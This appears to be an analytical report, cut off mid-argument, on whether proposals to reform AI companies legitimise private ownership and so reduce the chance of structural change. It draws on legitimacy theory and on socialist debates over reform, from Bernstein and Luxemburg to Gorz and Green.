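# Whether Reforming AI Companies Legitimises the Capitalist Structures They Work Within

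## The proposals and the objection to them

Private companies build most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others design the large models, run the data centres that train them and sell access to the results. Shareholders own these companies, which have to earn a return, or at least promise a big one, to keep raising money.

AI companies' products affect employment, medicine, news and war. For about a decade, researchers, employees, legislators and the companies themselves have proposed ways to make the industry behave better, from ethics teams to government vetting of new models. Most of these plans would leave the companies privately owned and producing for profit. A plan of this kind is a *reform proposal*. *Structural change* is a change to who owns and controls AI production and for what purpose, such as a move to public, worker or common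 ownership.

Some critics think proposals to reform AI companies do damage. A company with an ethics team and an outside auditor looks more acceptable than one with neither. If the economic arrangement behind the company then looks more acceptable too, people have less reason to demand a different one. Reformers have raised this *legitimation objection* against their own work. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) conceded that papers like theirs "could be seen as legitimizing the current structure".

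### Capitalist structures

The structure consists of four arrangements. Private ownership means particular people and firms hold the models, chips and data centres and decide who may use them. Production for profit means a company builds what it expects to sell for more than it costs, so a useful product that nobody will pay for tends not to get built. Investor control means those who supply capital can replace the directors or decline to fund the next round. Competition means a company that slows down or spends more on safety risks losing customers and staff to a rival that doesn't.

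These usually occur together, but they don't have to. A worker cooperative selling AI services would have no outside shareholders but would still have to beat its competitors. A state-owned company can pursue profit as hard as a private one. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, gives a real case that departs further from the usual pattern. Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres worked together to build Apertus, a language model, on public computers and not for private profit.

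A critic who blames "capitalism" for what AI companies do has not yet picked a remedy. A different kind of company charter might help if investors are the problem, but if the problem is competition, both a new charter and worker ownership of each company will do little.

### What the proposals would alter

The mildest proposals concern company conduct. They include published ethics principles and responsible AI (RAI) teams, whose staff work on fairness, accountability and other ethical effects of a company's systems. For example, Xie, Eslami and Zimmerman (2026), in *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise*, propose that design teams facing an ethical problem draw up several alternatives and look for one that earns as much without the harm. They intend this to complement regulation, because law is slow and companies ignore advice that costs them money. Workers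 can also press for better conduct. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, surveyed what nine kinds of actor could do, from managers to the media. One of their running examples is Google's withdrawal in 2018 from Project Maven, a US military project to classify drone video, after press coverage and protests by workers.

Other proposals would change the legal form of the company. The best known is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one.

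Outside rules, such as audits, licences, liability law and antitrust enforcement, bind a company whatever its charter says. Another example is an executive order of June 2026 that gives the US government early access to the most powerful models for national security vetting, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist publication.

Other proposals would redistribute the profits. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund for every citizen, including people with no money in the financial markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

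Finally, some proposals would change who owns AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would levy a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in their own stock. His office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a seven-member public commission would vote the shares and could use them to block company decisions.

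Reform starts to become structural change somewhere between the wealth fund and the Sanders bill. A fund that only pays dividends changes who gets the money but not who makes the decisions. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a 5% public stake in leading AI companies, which would have roughly the same effect. A 50% stake with votes would change ownership and share out control, but it would do much less to change the companies' purpose, since the public fund would grow when their shares rose.

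That is why socialists disagree about the bill. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) treats it as partial nationalisation, while the World Socialist Web Site says the companies would stay in private hands, with the state as a junior partner. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill meets one part of the definition of structural change and mostly fails another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) leaves less room for such disagreement. It proposes turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits, nationalising AI development, or handing it to an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

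The labels people give their own plans don't help much in classifying them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced the company's ideas by warning that incremental policy updates "won't be enough". The Schneier on Security essay calls for "structural reforms" and lists taxes, antitrust enforcement and a duty to stakeholders beyond the majority shareholders. These measures would all leave private owners in place, so they count as reform here.

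### The objection as an argument

Critics seldom set the legitimation objection out in full. It has five premises:

1. The harms that AI companies cause come chiefly from capitalist structures.
2. Reform proposals leave those structures in place.
3. Making or adopting such proposals raises the structures' standing, so that more people accept them as rightful.
4. This higher standing lowers the chance of structural change.
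5. Structural change is attainable, and it is better by enough to outweigh what the reforms would gain.

An example from the Schneier on Security essay illustrates the case for premise 1. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four. The software is the same either way, and the outcome depends on the incentive of whoever runs the practice. O'Neill and colleagues make the general claim that competition, profit and speed work against safety and ethics, and they quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI-driven unemployment: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system".

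The word "chiefly" makes the premise hard to defend. A publicly owned model can still get its facts wrong, and a public laboratory could still lose control of a system it did not understand. Some faults are hard to classify as technological or commercial. The essay lists flattery by chatbots as a technological problem, but attributes it to developers choosing to train models that please their users, which sounds much like a commercial motive.

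Premise 2 is almost true by definition for the first four kinds of proposal. It is doubtful only for proposals about ownership, where its truth depends on which of the four arrangements a critic has in mind.

Premise 3 moves the argument from economics to public opinion. One way it could come true is through ethics washing, in which companies display ethical commitments but don't act on them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term to cases where ethics "becomes a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". But the premise doesn't require anyone to be insincere. A reform that works might raise the standing of private ownership more than a sham would, because everyone could see the improvement.

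The premise also skips a step, because people may come to think better of one company without thinking better of the system it operates in. A well-behaved company may even make its rivals look worse. Making a proposal also differs from adopting one, since a workshop paper reaches only a few hundred specialists, while newspapers report on a new law or a large company's new charter.

Premise 4 needs a mechanism, and the labour journalist Hamilton Nolan offers one in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*. If the government held AI stock on everyone's behalf, he argues, hundreds of millions of Americans would start to think as investors. They would want the companies to profit, even from automating jobs and weakening labour. The World Socialist Web Site argues more bluntly that Sanders acts as a safety valve, releasing workers' anger before they can organise. Both arguments rest on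 untested predictions about how people would behave. A first success could instead lead people to ask for more.

Premise 5 contains two claims, that structural change is attainable and that it would be better by enough. On the first, there is at least some sign of public support. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported a survey in which 69% supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund. A survey result is far from legislation, though, and socialists disagree about whether this measure is structural. On the second, O'Neill and colleagues argue that the risks of advanced AI would probably be much lower in an economy that did not pursue growth. Nobody has built advanced AI in such an economy, so their argument rests on reasoning about incentives.

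### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The objection has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that reform has a hidden downside, which its advocates should take into account. The strong version is that people should not propose such reforms at all.

Let *G* be the good that a reform does, and *V* the extra value of structural change. Let *p* be the chance of structural change if nobody makes the proposal, and *q* the chance if somebody does. The hidden loss from making the proposal is (*p* − *q*) × *V*. The weak conclusion requires only that this loss be greater than zero, while the strong conclusion requires it to be greater than *G*.

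If a hypothetical reform lowers the chance of structural change from 5% to 4%, the strong conclusion holds only if structural change is worth more than a hundred times as much as the reform. If the reform lowers the chance from 50% to 25%, structural change has to be worth more than four times as much. Someone who thinks that private control of AI could end in catastrophe, and that common ownership would prevent it, may accept even the first ratio, but they have to argue for it.

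The strong conclusion falls if any of the premises does:

- Without premise 1, structural change would leave most of the harm untouched, so *V* shrinks, while reforms aimed at the real causes would do more good and *G* grows.
- Without premise 2, the proposal is itself a piece of structural change, and part of *V* arrives along with it.
- Without premise 3 or premise 4, the argument gives no reason to think that *q* is lower than *p*. A proposal might still get in the way by some other route, for instance by using up a legislature's time, but that would be a different objection and would need its own evidence.
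- Without premise 5, either *V* is too small or *p* is. A proposal cannot destroy more chance than there was to begin with, so if structural change had one chance in a thousand, *V* would have to exceed a thousand times *G* even for a proposal that ruined the prospect entirely.

The weak conclusion requires much less. Some of the harm must come from capitalist structures, but not necessarily most of it. A proposal must leave some part of those structures in place, as even the Sanders bill does. It must also make them seem slightly more legitimate, and this must make structural change slightly less likely. Structural change must be possible and an improvement, however small. A convinced reformer could accept all of this and still pursue reform, perhaps choosing different reforms or describing them more carefully.

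Writers on AI and capitalism hold a range of these positions. The World Socialist Web Site is near the strong end, and rejects a 50% public stake because it would give the industry "democratic" legitimacy. It calls instead for expropriation under workers' control. Nolan thinks the same fund would be a public relations coup for AI companies, but he still wants to regulate and tax them, which is also reform. He treats the hidden drawback as a reason to prefer one reform to another. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) attributes the damage to how companies commercialise the technology, but still recommends antitrust law and protection for workers and consumers. This is consistent, because premise 1 alone supports neither conclusion.

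One paper or one ethics team probably cannot affect the future of private ownership, but that doesn't settle much. The good that one paper does is usually tiny as well, and the strong conclusion depends on the ratio between that good and the paper's effect on private ownership.

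## What it means to legitimise an economic structure

According to premise 3, reform raises the standing of capitalist structures. That could mean that reform leads more people to approve of those structures, or that it makes them deserve approval. A critic who says "legitimise" usually means the first and suspects that the approval is undeserved.

### Descriptive and normative legitimacy

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, opens by asking, "Why do people put up with others' power over them? And should they?" The first question is about *descriptive legitimacy*, which an institution has when people regard it as rightful. The second is about *normative legitimacy*, which it has when it is actually rightful by some defensible standard. An employer can have a lot of descriptive legitimacy but little normative legitimacy, as when staff admire a boss who is secretly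 underpaying them.

The best-known descriptive account of legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. They may believe this because the regime is old, because they have faith in its leader or because they trust its legal procedures. Weber thought such belief made people's behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit did. Premise 4 relies on a similar idea, since a change in belief can protect private ownership only if private ownership depends partly on belief.

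The political theorist Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it, even if they have not judged it. For example, he said the British electoral system lost legitimacy before anyone publicly complained, because Britons still believed that elections should represent voters while the results drifted further from the votes cast. To be fully legitimate in Beetham's sense, power must follow established rules, beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates must justify those rules, and the subordinates must have shown consent through actions such as voting or signing a contract.

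Researchers who study organisations have stayed closer to Weber. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, separated pragmatic legitimacy, which depends on the audience's own interests, from moral legitimacy, which depends on approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which an organisation has when people take it for granted. Suchman's definition covered actions that people perceive as "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by their society's norms. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, dropped "desirable" because it confused legitimacy with status and reputation. An AI company that wins a prize for ethical design improves its reputation, but people can think a company ordinary, or even dislike it, without questioning its right to operate.

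This report keeps Weber's sense of descriptive legitimacy because the objection is about what people come to accept. Beetham's criticism is still useful because, on his account, a reform can make an institution easier to justify before anyone has noticed.

### Legitimation as a process

*Legitimation* is any process that raises an institution's descriptive legitimacy. Deephouse and his co-authors describe how regulators, journalists, investors, social movements and others form an impression of an organisation, judge it, and then endorse or challenge it. The organisation is then accepted, proper, debated or illegitimate. "Accepted" means that nobody has recently assessed its legitimacy, and "proper" means that somebody has assessed it and was satisfied.

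Deephouse and colleagues give the example of an old food company that shoppers take for granted and government inspectors regularly check and pass. They consider the company less secure with the inspectors than with the shoppers, because an inspection can go badly. This creates a difficulty for premise 3. If private AI development is audited or licensed, people no longer simply take it for granted and officials must keep approving it, which might weaken its position. But a state agency's approval is also one of the usual reasons why everyone else stops questioning something. The effect probably depends on whether people already question the company, since an audit raises doubts about a company that had faced none but may settle them during a scandal. The large AI companies are already the subject of public argument, so the critics' prediction is more plausible for them.

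An auditor's approval covers one company, not the economic system. Deephouse and colleagues use Hirsch and Andrews's distinction between two kinds of challenge. A performance challenge accuses an organisation of failing at its job, for example by saying that its chatbot gives patients bad advice. A value challenge disputes whether the organisation should have that job at all, for example by saying that no private owner should control the technology. Most reforms answer only performance challenges. People may well conclude that the value challenge has been answered too, but a critic has to show that people draw this conclusion.

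### Five ways a reform could protect private ownership

*Endorsement* is the most familiar way to legitimise a structure. When a respected scientist joins a company's safety board, people who trust the scientist come to trust the arrangement. Beetham's account suggests why the scientist's private reservations may do little to prevent this. He held that public acts of consent confer legitimacy whatever the motive behind them, partly because the powerful can show them to third parties. For example, a company can list a board member on its website even if that member votes against it at every meeting.

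*Relief* reduces people's grievances. If a company pays generous severance to the people its software replaces, fewer of them will protest, though they may still think the owners have no right to the profits. A fall in protest is therefore poor evidence that anyone's beliefs have changed.

*Narrowing* happens when public debate shrinks to the issues that the reform covers. The sociologists Meyer and Scott, quoted by Deephouse and colleagues, described a perfectly legitimate organisation as one "confronted by no alternatives". Ethics guidelines could narrow debate in this way. *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network* (Steinhoff, 2023) cites analyses which found that such guidelines focus on accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers can build technical fixes, and contain little about solidarity or welfare. Someone who learned the subject from these documents might debate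 how to measure fairness in hiring software without ever asking who should own it. But the question of ownership still reached the US Senate in 2026, with the Sanders bill, after about a decade of guidelines. The guidelines may have delayed it, but nobody has shown that they did.

*Absorption* removes critics from the opposition by bringing them into the company. A campaigner who takes a job at an AI company has less time to campaign and may also be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

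*Durability* is the simplest sense, and it needs no change in anyone's beliefs. A system that fails less often lasts longer. Suppose mandatory testing catches a flaw that would have caused a disaster, and the disaster would have led a government to take over the leading laboratories. The laboratories stay private, but the public thinks no better of them because it doesn't know how close they came to disaster.

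Durability may be the most serious of the five for someone who wants structural change, although it is not a form of legitimation. It applies most strongly to the reforms that work best, and it lowers *q*, the chance of structural change once somebody makes the proposal, even if premise 3 is false. But a critic who opposes the testing for this reason has to accept the disaster's victims in order to keep the opportunity open, and their lives are part of *G*, the good that the reform would have done.

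These differences affect what a reformer can do about the problem. A researcher worried about endorsement or narrowing can write more carefully, for instance by saying that an audit leaves the question of ownership open. Careful wording cannot remove any legitimacy the structure gains because a safety test is effective.

### Ethics washing, capture, co-optation and complicity

Critics of AI companies use several other charges almost interchangeably with legitimation.

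Ethics washing is an attempt at legitimation, and it may fail. Elsayed's *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) gives the example of a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Steinhoff points to research on greenwashing, the environmental version, which suggests that audiences "are not so easily duped". Proof that a company is ethics washing therefore does not show that anyone thinks better of the company, let alone of capitalism.

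Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The agency favours the industry through rules, exemptions and enforcement, often in proceedings that few people follow. It may also reassure the public, but capture doesn't require this.

The American sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity in the American South. He used the word for bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to the organisation. Sometimes the outsiders got seats without power, but sometimes they got real power and used it, as when established farming interests shaped the agency's agricultural programme to their advantage. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields*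 (2021), a later chapter building on Selznick, treats co-optation as an offer to share power that signals legitimacy while reproducing entrenched power.

Political scientists have since narrowed the term "co-optation". In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson define co-opting opponents as getting them to work with you without giving them any new advantages. The opponents then stop looking independent and lose their credibility. Holdo (2020) argues in *Power Games* that even an elite that cares only about keeping power may often do better not to co-opt its opponents. A critic's approval helps an AI company only while the critic seems independent, so a company that absorbs a critic completely may make the endorsement it wanted useless.

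Complicity is a moral charge against a person who knowingly contributes to someone else's wrongdoing. Unlike legitimation, it doesn't depend on public opinion. An engineer who secretly improves an abusive surveillance system is complicit but doesn't legitimise the system, because nobody knows about the work. An academic who praises a company in good faith, on the evidence available at the time, may legitimise it without being complicit.

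### Three test cases

Suppose an AI company gives an outside panel the power to block its products. The panel blocks one that would have hurt people, and newspapers report it. This very probably legitimises the company. It isn't ethics washing, because the company acts as it presents itself, or co-optation in Holdo and Bengtsson's sense, because the panel's members gained a power they didn't have before. Whether it also legitimises private ownership depends on what readers conclude. Some will decide that private companies can govern themselves, while others will notice that it took outsiders to stop the product and will want outsiders in charge of the rest of the industry.

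Suppose engineers at another company change how its chatbot responds to people in distress. Fewer users come to harm, but the company never announces the change. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) distinguishes conduct that people perceive as meeting their expectations from conduct that actually meets them. The chatbot now meets people's expectations better, but nobody perceives it, so no legitimation has taken place by the definition used here. Beetham could still say that the company's power had become easier to justify. The change could also protect the company by relief, since fewer families have a grievance, and by durability, since there are fewer scandals to survive.

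In the last case, a company launches a well-publicised ethics programme that achieves nothing, and a journalist finds out. This is ethics washing if the company never meant to act on the programme, but only failure if the staff tried hard to make it work, though the public may not see the difference. Elsayed argues that false claims about AI bring a company legitimacy in the short term but reduce trust in it once they are exposed. The argument is conceptual and draws on the greenwashing literature, so Elsayed doesn't estimate how large either effect is or how often companies are caught. A company that is caught ends up with less legitimacy than it started with. Private ownership may or may not lose legitimacy too, since a competitor can present itself as the honest alternative.

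Of these cases, only the reform that was both sincere and effective clearly involves legitimation. Critics who look for legitimation mainly in corporate hypocrisy are likely to miss the cases where it is strongest.

### How capitalism absorbs criticism

In *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, the French sociologists Boltanski and Chiapello (2005) ask why criticism of capitalism had come to seem so powerless. They argue that capitalism needs a "spirit", a set of ideas that gives people reasons beyond their wages to commit themselves to it. Profit-seeking alone cannot supply these reasons, so they are taken from elsewhere, often from capitalism's opponents.

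As Tutt (2010) explains in *The Disenchantment of Inauthenticity*, Boltanski and Chiapello's book examines how capitalism interacts with two kinds of critique. The social critique is directed at poverty, inequality and selfishness, and the artistic critique at work that is dull, regimented and inauthentic. Both were prominent in France in May 1968, when students and workers brought much of the country to a halt. On Boltanski and Chiapello's account, employers first answered the social critique with higher pay and better job protection. That was expensive and didn't end the unrest, so during the 1970s they turned to the artistic critique and offered autonomy, teamwork and flexible hours.

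*The New Spirit of Capitalism* compares French management texts of the 1960s with those of the 1990s. The later texts praised creativity, networks and workers who move from project to project, in language that borrowed heavily from the rebels of 1968. Workers gained autonomy, but subcontracting, temporary contracts and weaker unions left them less secure, and the social critique of capitalism lost much of its force.

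This extends the account of absorption above, because companies can adopt the criticism without bringing in the critics. An AI company could turn demands for explainable or "human-centred" systems into features that it advertises and sells, while leaving demands about who owns the systems and who gets the profits unanswered. On this view, a reformer can help to renew capitalism without ever working for a company or praising one.

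Reformers can also take some encouragement from this account, because companies had to change to absorb the artistic critique, and some workers got things they had wanted. In Verso's *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, Boltanski adds in retrospect that feminist movements, demands for autonomy and ecological awareness led to new legal freedoms, though these remain contested and fragile.

The evidence comes from management texts, so it shows what their writers wanted managers to think, but not whether French workers came to regard capitalism as more rightful or put up with the new arrangements because unemployment was high. Boltanski himself names mass unemployment and the relocation of production to low-wage countries among the forces central to the book's analysis.

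### When greater acceptance is deserved

If a reform removes a real wrong, people may be right to think better of the system that adopted it. Beetham's history of industrial work gives an example. Early factory owners could do without their workers' consent, because the work took little skill and workers were easy to replace. Later, when owners needed better work and workers had organised, employers recognised collective bargaining, and the relationship became more legitimate. Workers who resented their employers less as a result were hardly being misled.

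A critic can reply that people tend to extend their acceptance beyond what a reform has improved. Less bias in a hiring system is a reason to think better of the system, but not a reason to think its owners should keep all the profit from it. It also matters who has become more accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tommie Shelby's observation that political institutions often lack legitimacy for oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust. A reform could raise average approval by reassuring comfortable people who were never at risk.

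How people came to their view also matters. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the power the justification is supposed to support. By this test, approval counts for little if it follows from an AI company's advertising, and for more if it follows from a fall in injuries.

These replies narrow the reformers' point but don't defeat it. Some of the extra acceptance will be deserved, so a critic is wrong to treat every gain in legitimacy as a trick. But deserved acceptance can delay structural change as effectively as undeserved acceptance. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. Similarly, a reformed AI industry could earn its acceptance and still be worse than a publicly owned one. The critic's case then has to rest on premise 5, that the alternative is attainable and sufficiently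 better, and an accusation of deceit doesn't strengthen that case.

### Whether anyone's beliefs changed

In *The Concept of Legitimation in the Sociology of Law* (1983), the legal scholar Alan Hyde argued that sociologists of law would do better without the concept of legitimation. Scholars kept asserting that courts and legal reforms legitimised the social order, he said, but they had not shown that people's beliefs had changed or that those beliefs explained why people obeyed. Fear of punishment, self-interest and habit might explain obedience just as well.

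To show that an AI company's ethics board legitimised private ownership, a critic would need evidence that people heard of the board, that they thought better of private ownership as a result, and that this made them less likely to support or work for an alternative. Critics usually offer evidence only that the board existed and that the company advertised it.

Beliefs may also matter less than the objection assumes. Beetham accepts that incentives and force can keep an unpopular system going for a long time. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had lost their legitimacy well before 1989 but lasted until it was clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. Private ownership of AI rests on property law, contracts and the fact that most people need a wage. If the survey Stanciuc reported is roughly right, most Americans already favour taking a large part of AI into public ownership,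 so belief in the owners' rights is probably not the main obstacle.

Beetham answers this sort of scepticism by arguing that legitimacy affects how well people cooperate and whether a system survives a shock, even when it doesn't decide whether they obey from day to day. It matters most where the powerful need skilled and willing work. AI companies are an extreme case, because they depend on researchers who are hard to replace and can easily find another job. Beetham also observes that the elaborate justifications of early capitalism were aimed at the consciences of the powerful, not the workers. The most important audience for an AI company's ethics programme may therefore be its own staff and executives. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven after workers protested suggests that staff opinion can change what a company does, though the company's ownership stayed the same.

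Hyde's criticism also does not affect durability, or most of relief and absorption, because these can work without any change in belief. It applies most strongly to endorsement and narrowing, the two that critics of AI ethics mention most. Researchers could test both. According to *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026), scholars increasingly study how individuals judge legitimacy, though of organisations rather than economic systems. Experiments on whether a modest policy reduces support for a stronger one come closer to testing the objection, although someone can support a tax or a safety rule without a view on whether private ownership is rightful.

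## Reforms that preserve a system and reforms that weaken it

Premise 2 is usually true on the day a reform takes effect. If a legislature passes an audit law on Monday, the same shareholders own the company on Tuesday. But the legitimation objection is about the chance of structural change later, and a reform that leaves ownership alone today could still make ownership easier to change. Proposing such a reform would then raise the chance of structural change (*q* would exceed *p*), and the hidden loss would become a hidden gain. Socialists have argued for more than a century about whether any reforms work like this, and how to recognise them.

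### Bernstein and Luxemburg

In the late 1890s Eduard Bernstein, a prominent German Social Democrat, scandalised his party by writing that the ultimate aim of socialism was nothing to him and the movement was everything. He explained in *Evolutionary Socialism* that he did have a general aim, but he rejected fixing its details in advance and holding to them whatever the facts turned out to be. He thought a steady advance was more likely to last than anything won through a catastrophic crash.

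Bernstein was also answering an early argument similar to the legitimation objection. Some Marxists expected socialism to arrive as wealth became concentrated in fewer hands. Karl Kautsky, a leading theorist of the party, said that if the number of capitalists was growing, socialists were moving away from their goal. Bernstein replied that anyone who believed this ought to help the rich get richer, or at least do nothing to stop them, and that the party didn't vote that way on taxes. He also cited Marx's praise for Britain's Factory Law of 1847, which Marx credited with the "physical and moral regeneration" of Lancashire's textile workers.

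The revolutionary Marxist Rosa Luxemburg wrote the best-known reply to Bernstein. In *Reform or Revolution*, she argued that people who choose legal reform instead of revolution have picked "a different goal", not a slower road to the same one. Her main reason was that no law orders workers to work for a capitalist. They do so because they own no means of production, and she thought no legislation within capitalism could give them any. A serf's duties, by contrast, were written into feudal law and could be repealed one at a time.

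Her argument works better for wage labour than for ownership. Shares and patents exist because the law defines them, and governments have nationalised whole industries by statute, as Britain did with coal mining in 1947. The miners still worked for wages afterwards, which is closer to what she would have predicted. A statute could similarly transfer an AI company's shares to the public and leave it just as dependent on selling its products and beating its rivals.

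Luxemburg supported the struggle for reforms as a means to social revolution, and she valued democratic rights because workers could use them to learn their own interests and gain power. She observed that legal reforms had once strengthened the rising middle class until it could seize power, which is a case of *q* rising above *p*. Her party and Bernstein's followers did much the same things from day to day, such as trade union work and campaigns for social legislation. The difference, Luxemburg wrote, was "not in the what, but in the how". If she was right, two people could campaign for the same AI audit law, one believing it was all the change needed and the other seeing it as a first step towards replacing capitalism, and nobody could tell their aims apart by reading the bill.

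### Gorz's two kinds of reform

The Austrian-French writer André Gorz distinguished two kinds of reform in *Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964, when Western Europe was getting richer and revolution looked remote. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) quotes his definitions. A *reformist reform* aims only at what counts as rational and practical within the existing system and its policies. The people who design a *non-reformist reform* start from human needs and ask what "should be made possible" to meet them, not what the existing system and its administration allow.

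Both definitions concern how people arrive at a reform, not its effects. Taken literally, they would count a reform designed from a noble vision of the future as non-reformist even if it achieved nothing. Engler and Engler (2021), in *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, accept that Gorz was sometimes ambiguous and draw some further features of non-reformist reforms from his writing. Such a reform is a step in a longer programme rather than an end in itself. How people win it also matters, so a pay rise won through a bitter strike is different from the same rise granted as a favour. Once in force, the reform shifts power away from elites.

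Gorz heard the legitimation objection from the French left, where some leaders worried that a real improvement in workers' lives would make capitalism more bearable and so strengthen it. He called this "fossilized thinking". He argued that most people in rich countries were no longer desperate enough to revolt, and that a movement that refused partial gains would never become strong enough to achieve its larger aims. He still thought capitalism could absorb any gain that the movement failed to follow up quickly. A union making a deal with an employer would have to "dirty its hands" and risk legitimising the boss's power, but he wrote that this risk "must be run" because there was "no other way".

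Engler and Engler describe how, after a partial victory, supporters can go home and some never come back, politicians can pose at the signing ceremony and get the credit, and good organisers can turn into comfortable officials. These effects, described earlier as relief, endorsement and absorption, can follow even from reforms that do a lot of good.

Gorz's own example shows how much a reform's effect depends on its details. A plan to build 500,000 homes could subsidise private developers. Or the state could expropriate the landowners and build the homes as a public service, which would take a major source of profit out of private hands. Two plans for public data centres might differ in the same way, even if they were announced under the same name. A government could rent the machines cheaply to AI companies, or it could use them to train publicly owned models like Apertus.

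### Removing, building and organising

In *Politics of Abolition*, the Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen (1974) drew on the campaign against prisons to distinguish positive reforms from negative ones. A *positive reform*, which isn't necessarily a good one, adds to a system or improves it, so that it works better and becomes harder to abolish. A *negative reform* removes something the system depends on. Making a police force's face recognition software more accurate is a positive reform in this sense, and banning the police from using it is a negative one.

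Mathiesen's distinction is easier to apply than Gorz's because it depends on what a measure adds or takes away, not on what its proponents intended. It also fits a concern among reformers of American policing. According to *Civil Justice and Abolition*, reforms such as body cameras and better training have often come with more resources for the police, which is part of the reason scholars have started calling for non-reformist reforms instead. A purely negative approach builds nothing, though, and someone who wants AI under common ownership will eventually need models, computers and people who know how to run them.

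The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished state power, which comes from making and enforcing rules, from economic power, which comes from controlling resources, and social power, which comes from getting people to act together voluntarily. In a just economy, he thought, social power would direct the other two. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (Balch, 2024) summarises his three strategies for reaching such an economy. A *symbiotic* strategy extends popular power through existing institutions, often with the state's help. An *interstitial* strategy builds alternatives at the edges of the system, as a worker-owned AI company would. A *ruptural* strategy breaks up the existing structure and replaces it with new institutions.

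Wright's scheme includes reforms that don't confront the system directly. A symbiotic reform may suit companies as well as their opponents, and that alone doesn't make it worthless to the opponents.

The legal scholar Amna Akbar has since brought a more combative version of Gorz's idea into American legal scholarship. In *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* (2023), she says that such reforms aim to "undermine the prevailing political, economic, social order" and construct a different one while building democratic power. Her criteria require them to look beyond the law, provoke conflict, intervene in the balance of power, and build democratic organisations that prepare to govern. In a shorter LPE Project essay, *A Horizon Beyond Legalism*, she calls reform an ongoing struggle, not an end goal.

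By Akbar's standards, a campaign for an AI safety law could lose the vote and still do well if it left behind a new union of data-centre workers. A campaign by lobbyists that got the same law passed without involving anyone else would do badly, however many accidents the law prevented. That seems too harsh, because the good done to people who would otherwise have been hurt belongs in *G* whether or not anybody organised.

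### How a sequence of improvements can get stuck

Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, applied Gorz's distinction to computing. He argues that data scientists propose almost only reformist reforms, because they are trained to take an institution's goals as given and help it reach them more accurately. He compares this habit to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that gives the biggest immediate improvement.

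Suppose a policy area starts with a score of 40 out of 100 and could take either of two routes from there. The scores below are invented.

| | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 50 | 52 | 48 |
| Route B | 44 | 60 | 90 |

A greedy algorithm compares 50 with 44 and takes Route A. It then moves from 50 to 52 and stops, because going on would lower the score to 48 and going back would lower it to 50. Computer scientists call such a point a local maximum. Route B would have reached 90, but the algorithm rejected it because its first step scored 6 points lower. The mistake was judging the two reforms only by their immediate results, not preferring small reforms to large ones, since both first steps were improvements.

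Success on Route A can also make it harder to switch to Route B. With these numbers, someone who switches after two steps has to go back to the start and lose 12 points before gaining any, whereas they would have lost none by switching at the beginning.

But the trap exists only if a society must give up what it gained on Route A to start on Route B. Many AI reforms don't seem to require that. For example, a government that wanted to buy an AI company wouldn't first have to repeal the law that made the company test its models, and it would probably find the test results useful. The analogy therefore shows that a series of improvements can end in the wrong place, but not that it usually will.

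In Green's main example, the routes do compete. In much of the United States, people charged with a crime have had to pay cash bail to stay out of jail until trial, so defendants who can't afford it stay locked up. Data scientists, legislators and some defence organisations proposed replacing bail with *pretrial risk assessments*, algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss the court date. Judges would then decide whom to detain based on predicted risk instead of money. The other route is to end cash bail and stop jailing people before trial.

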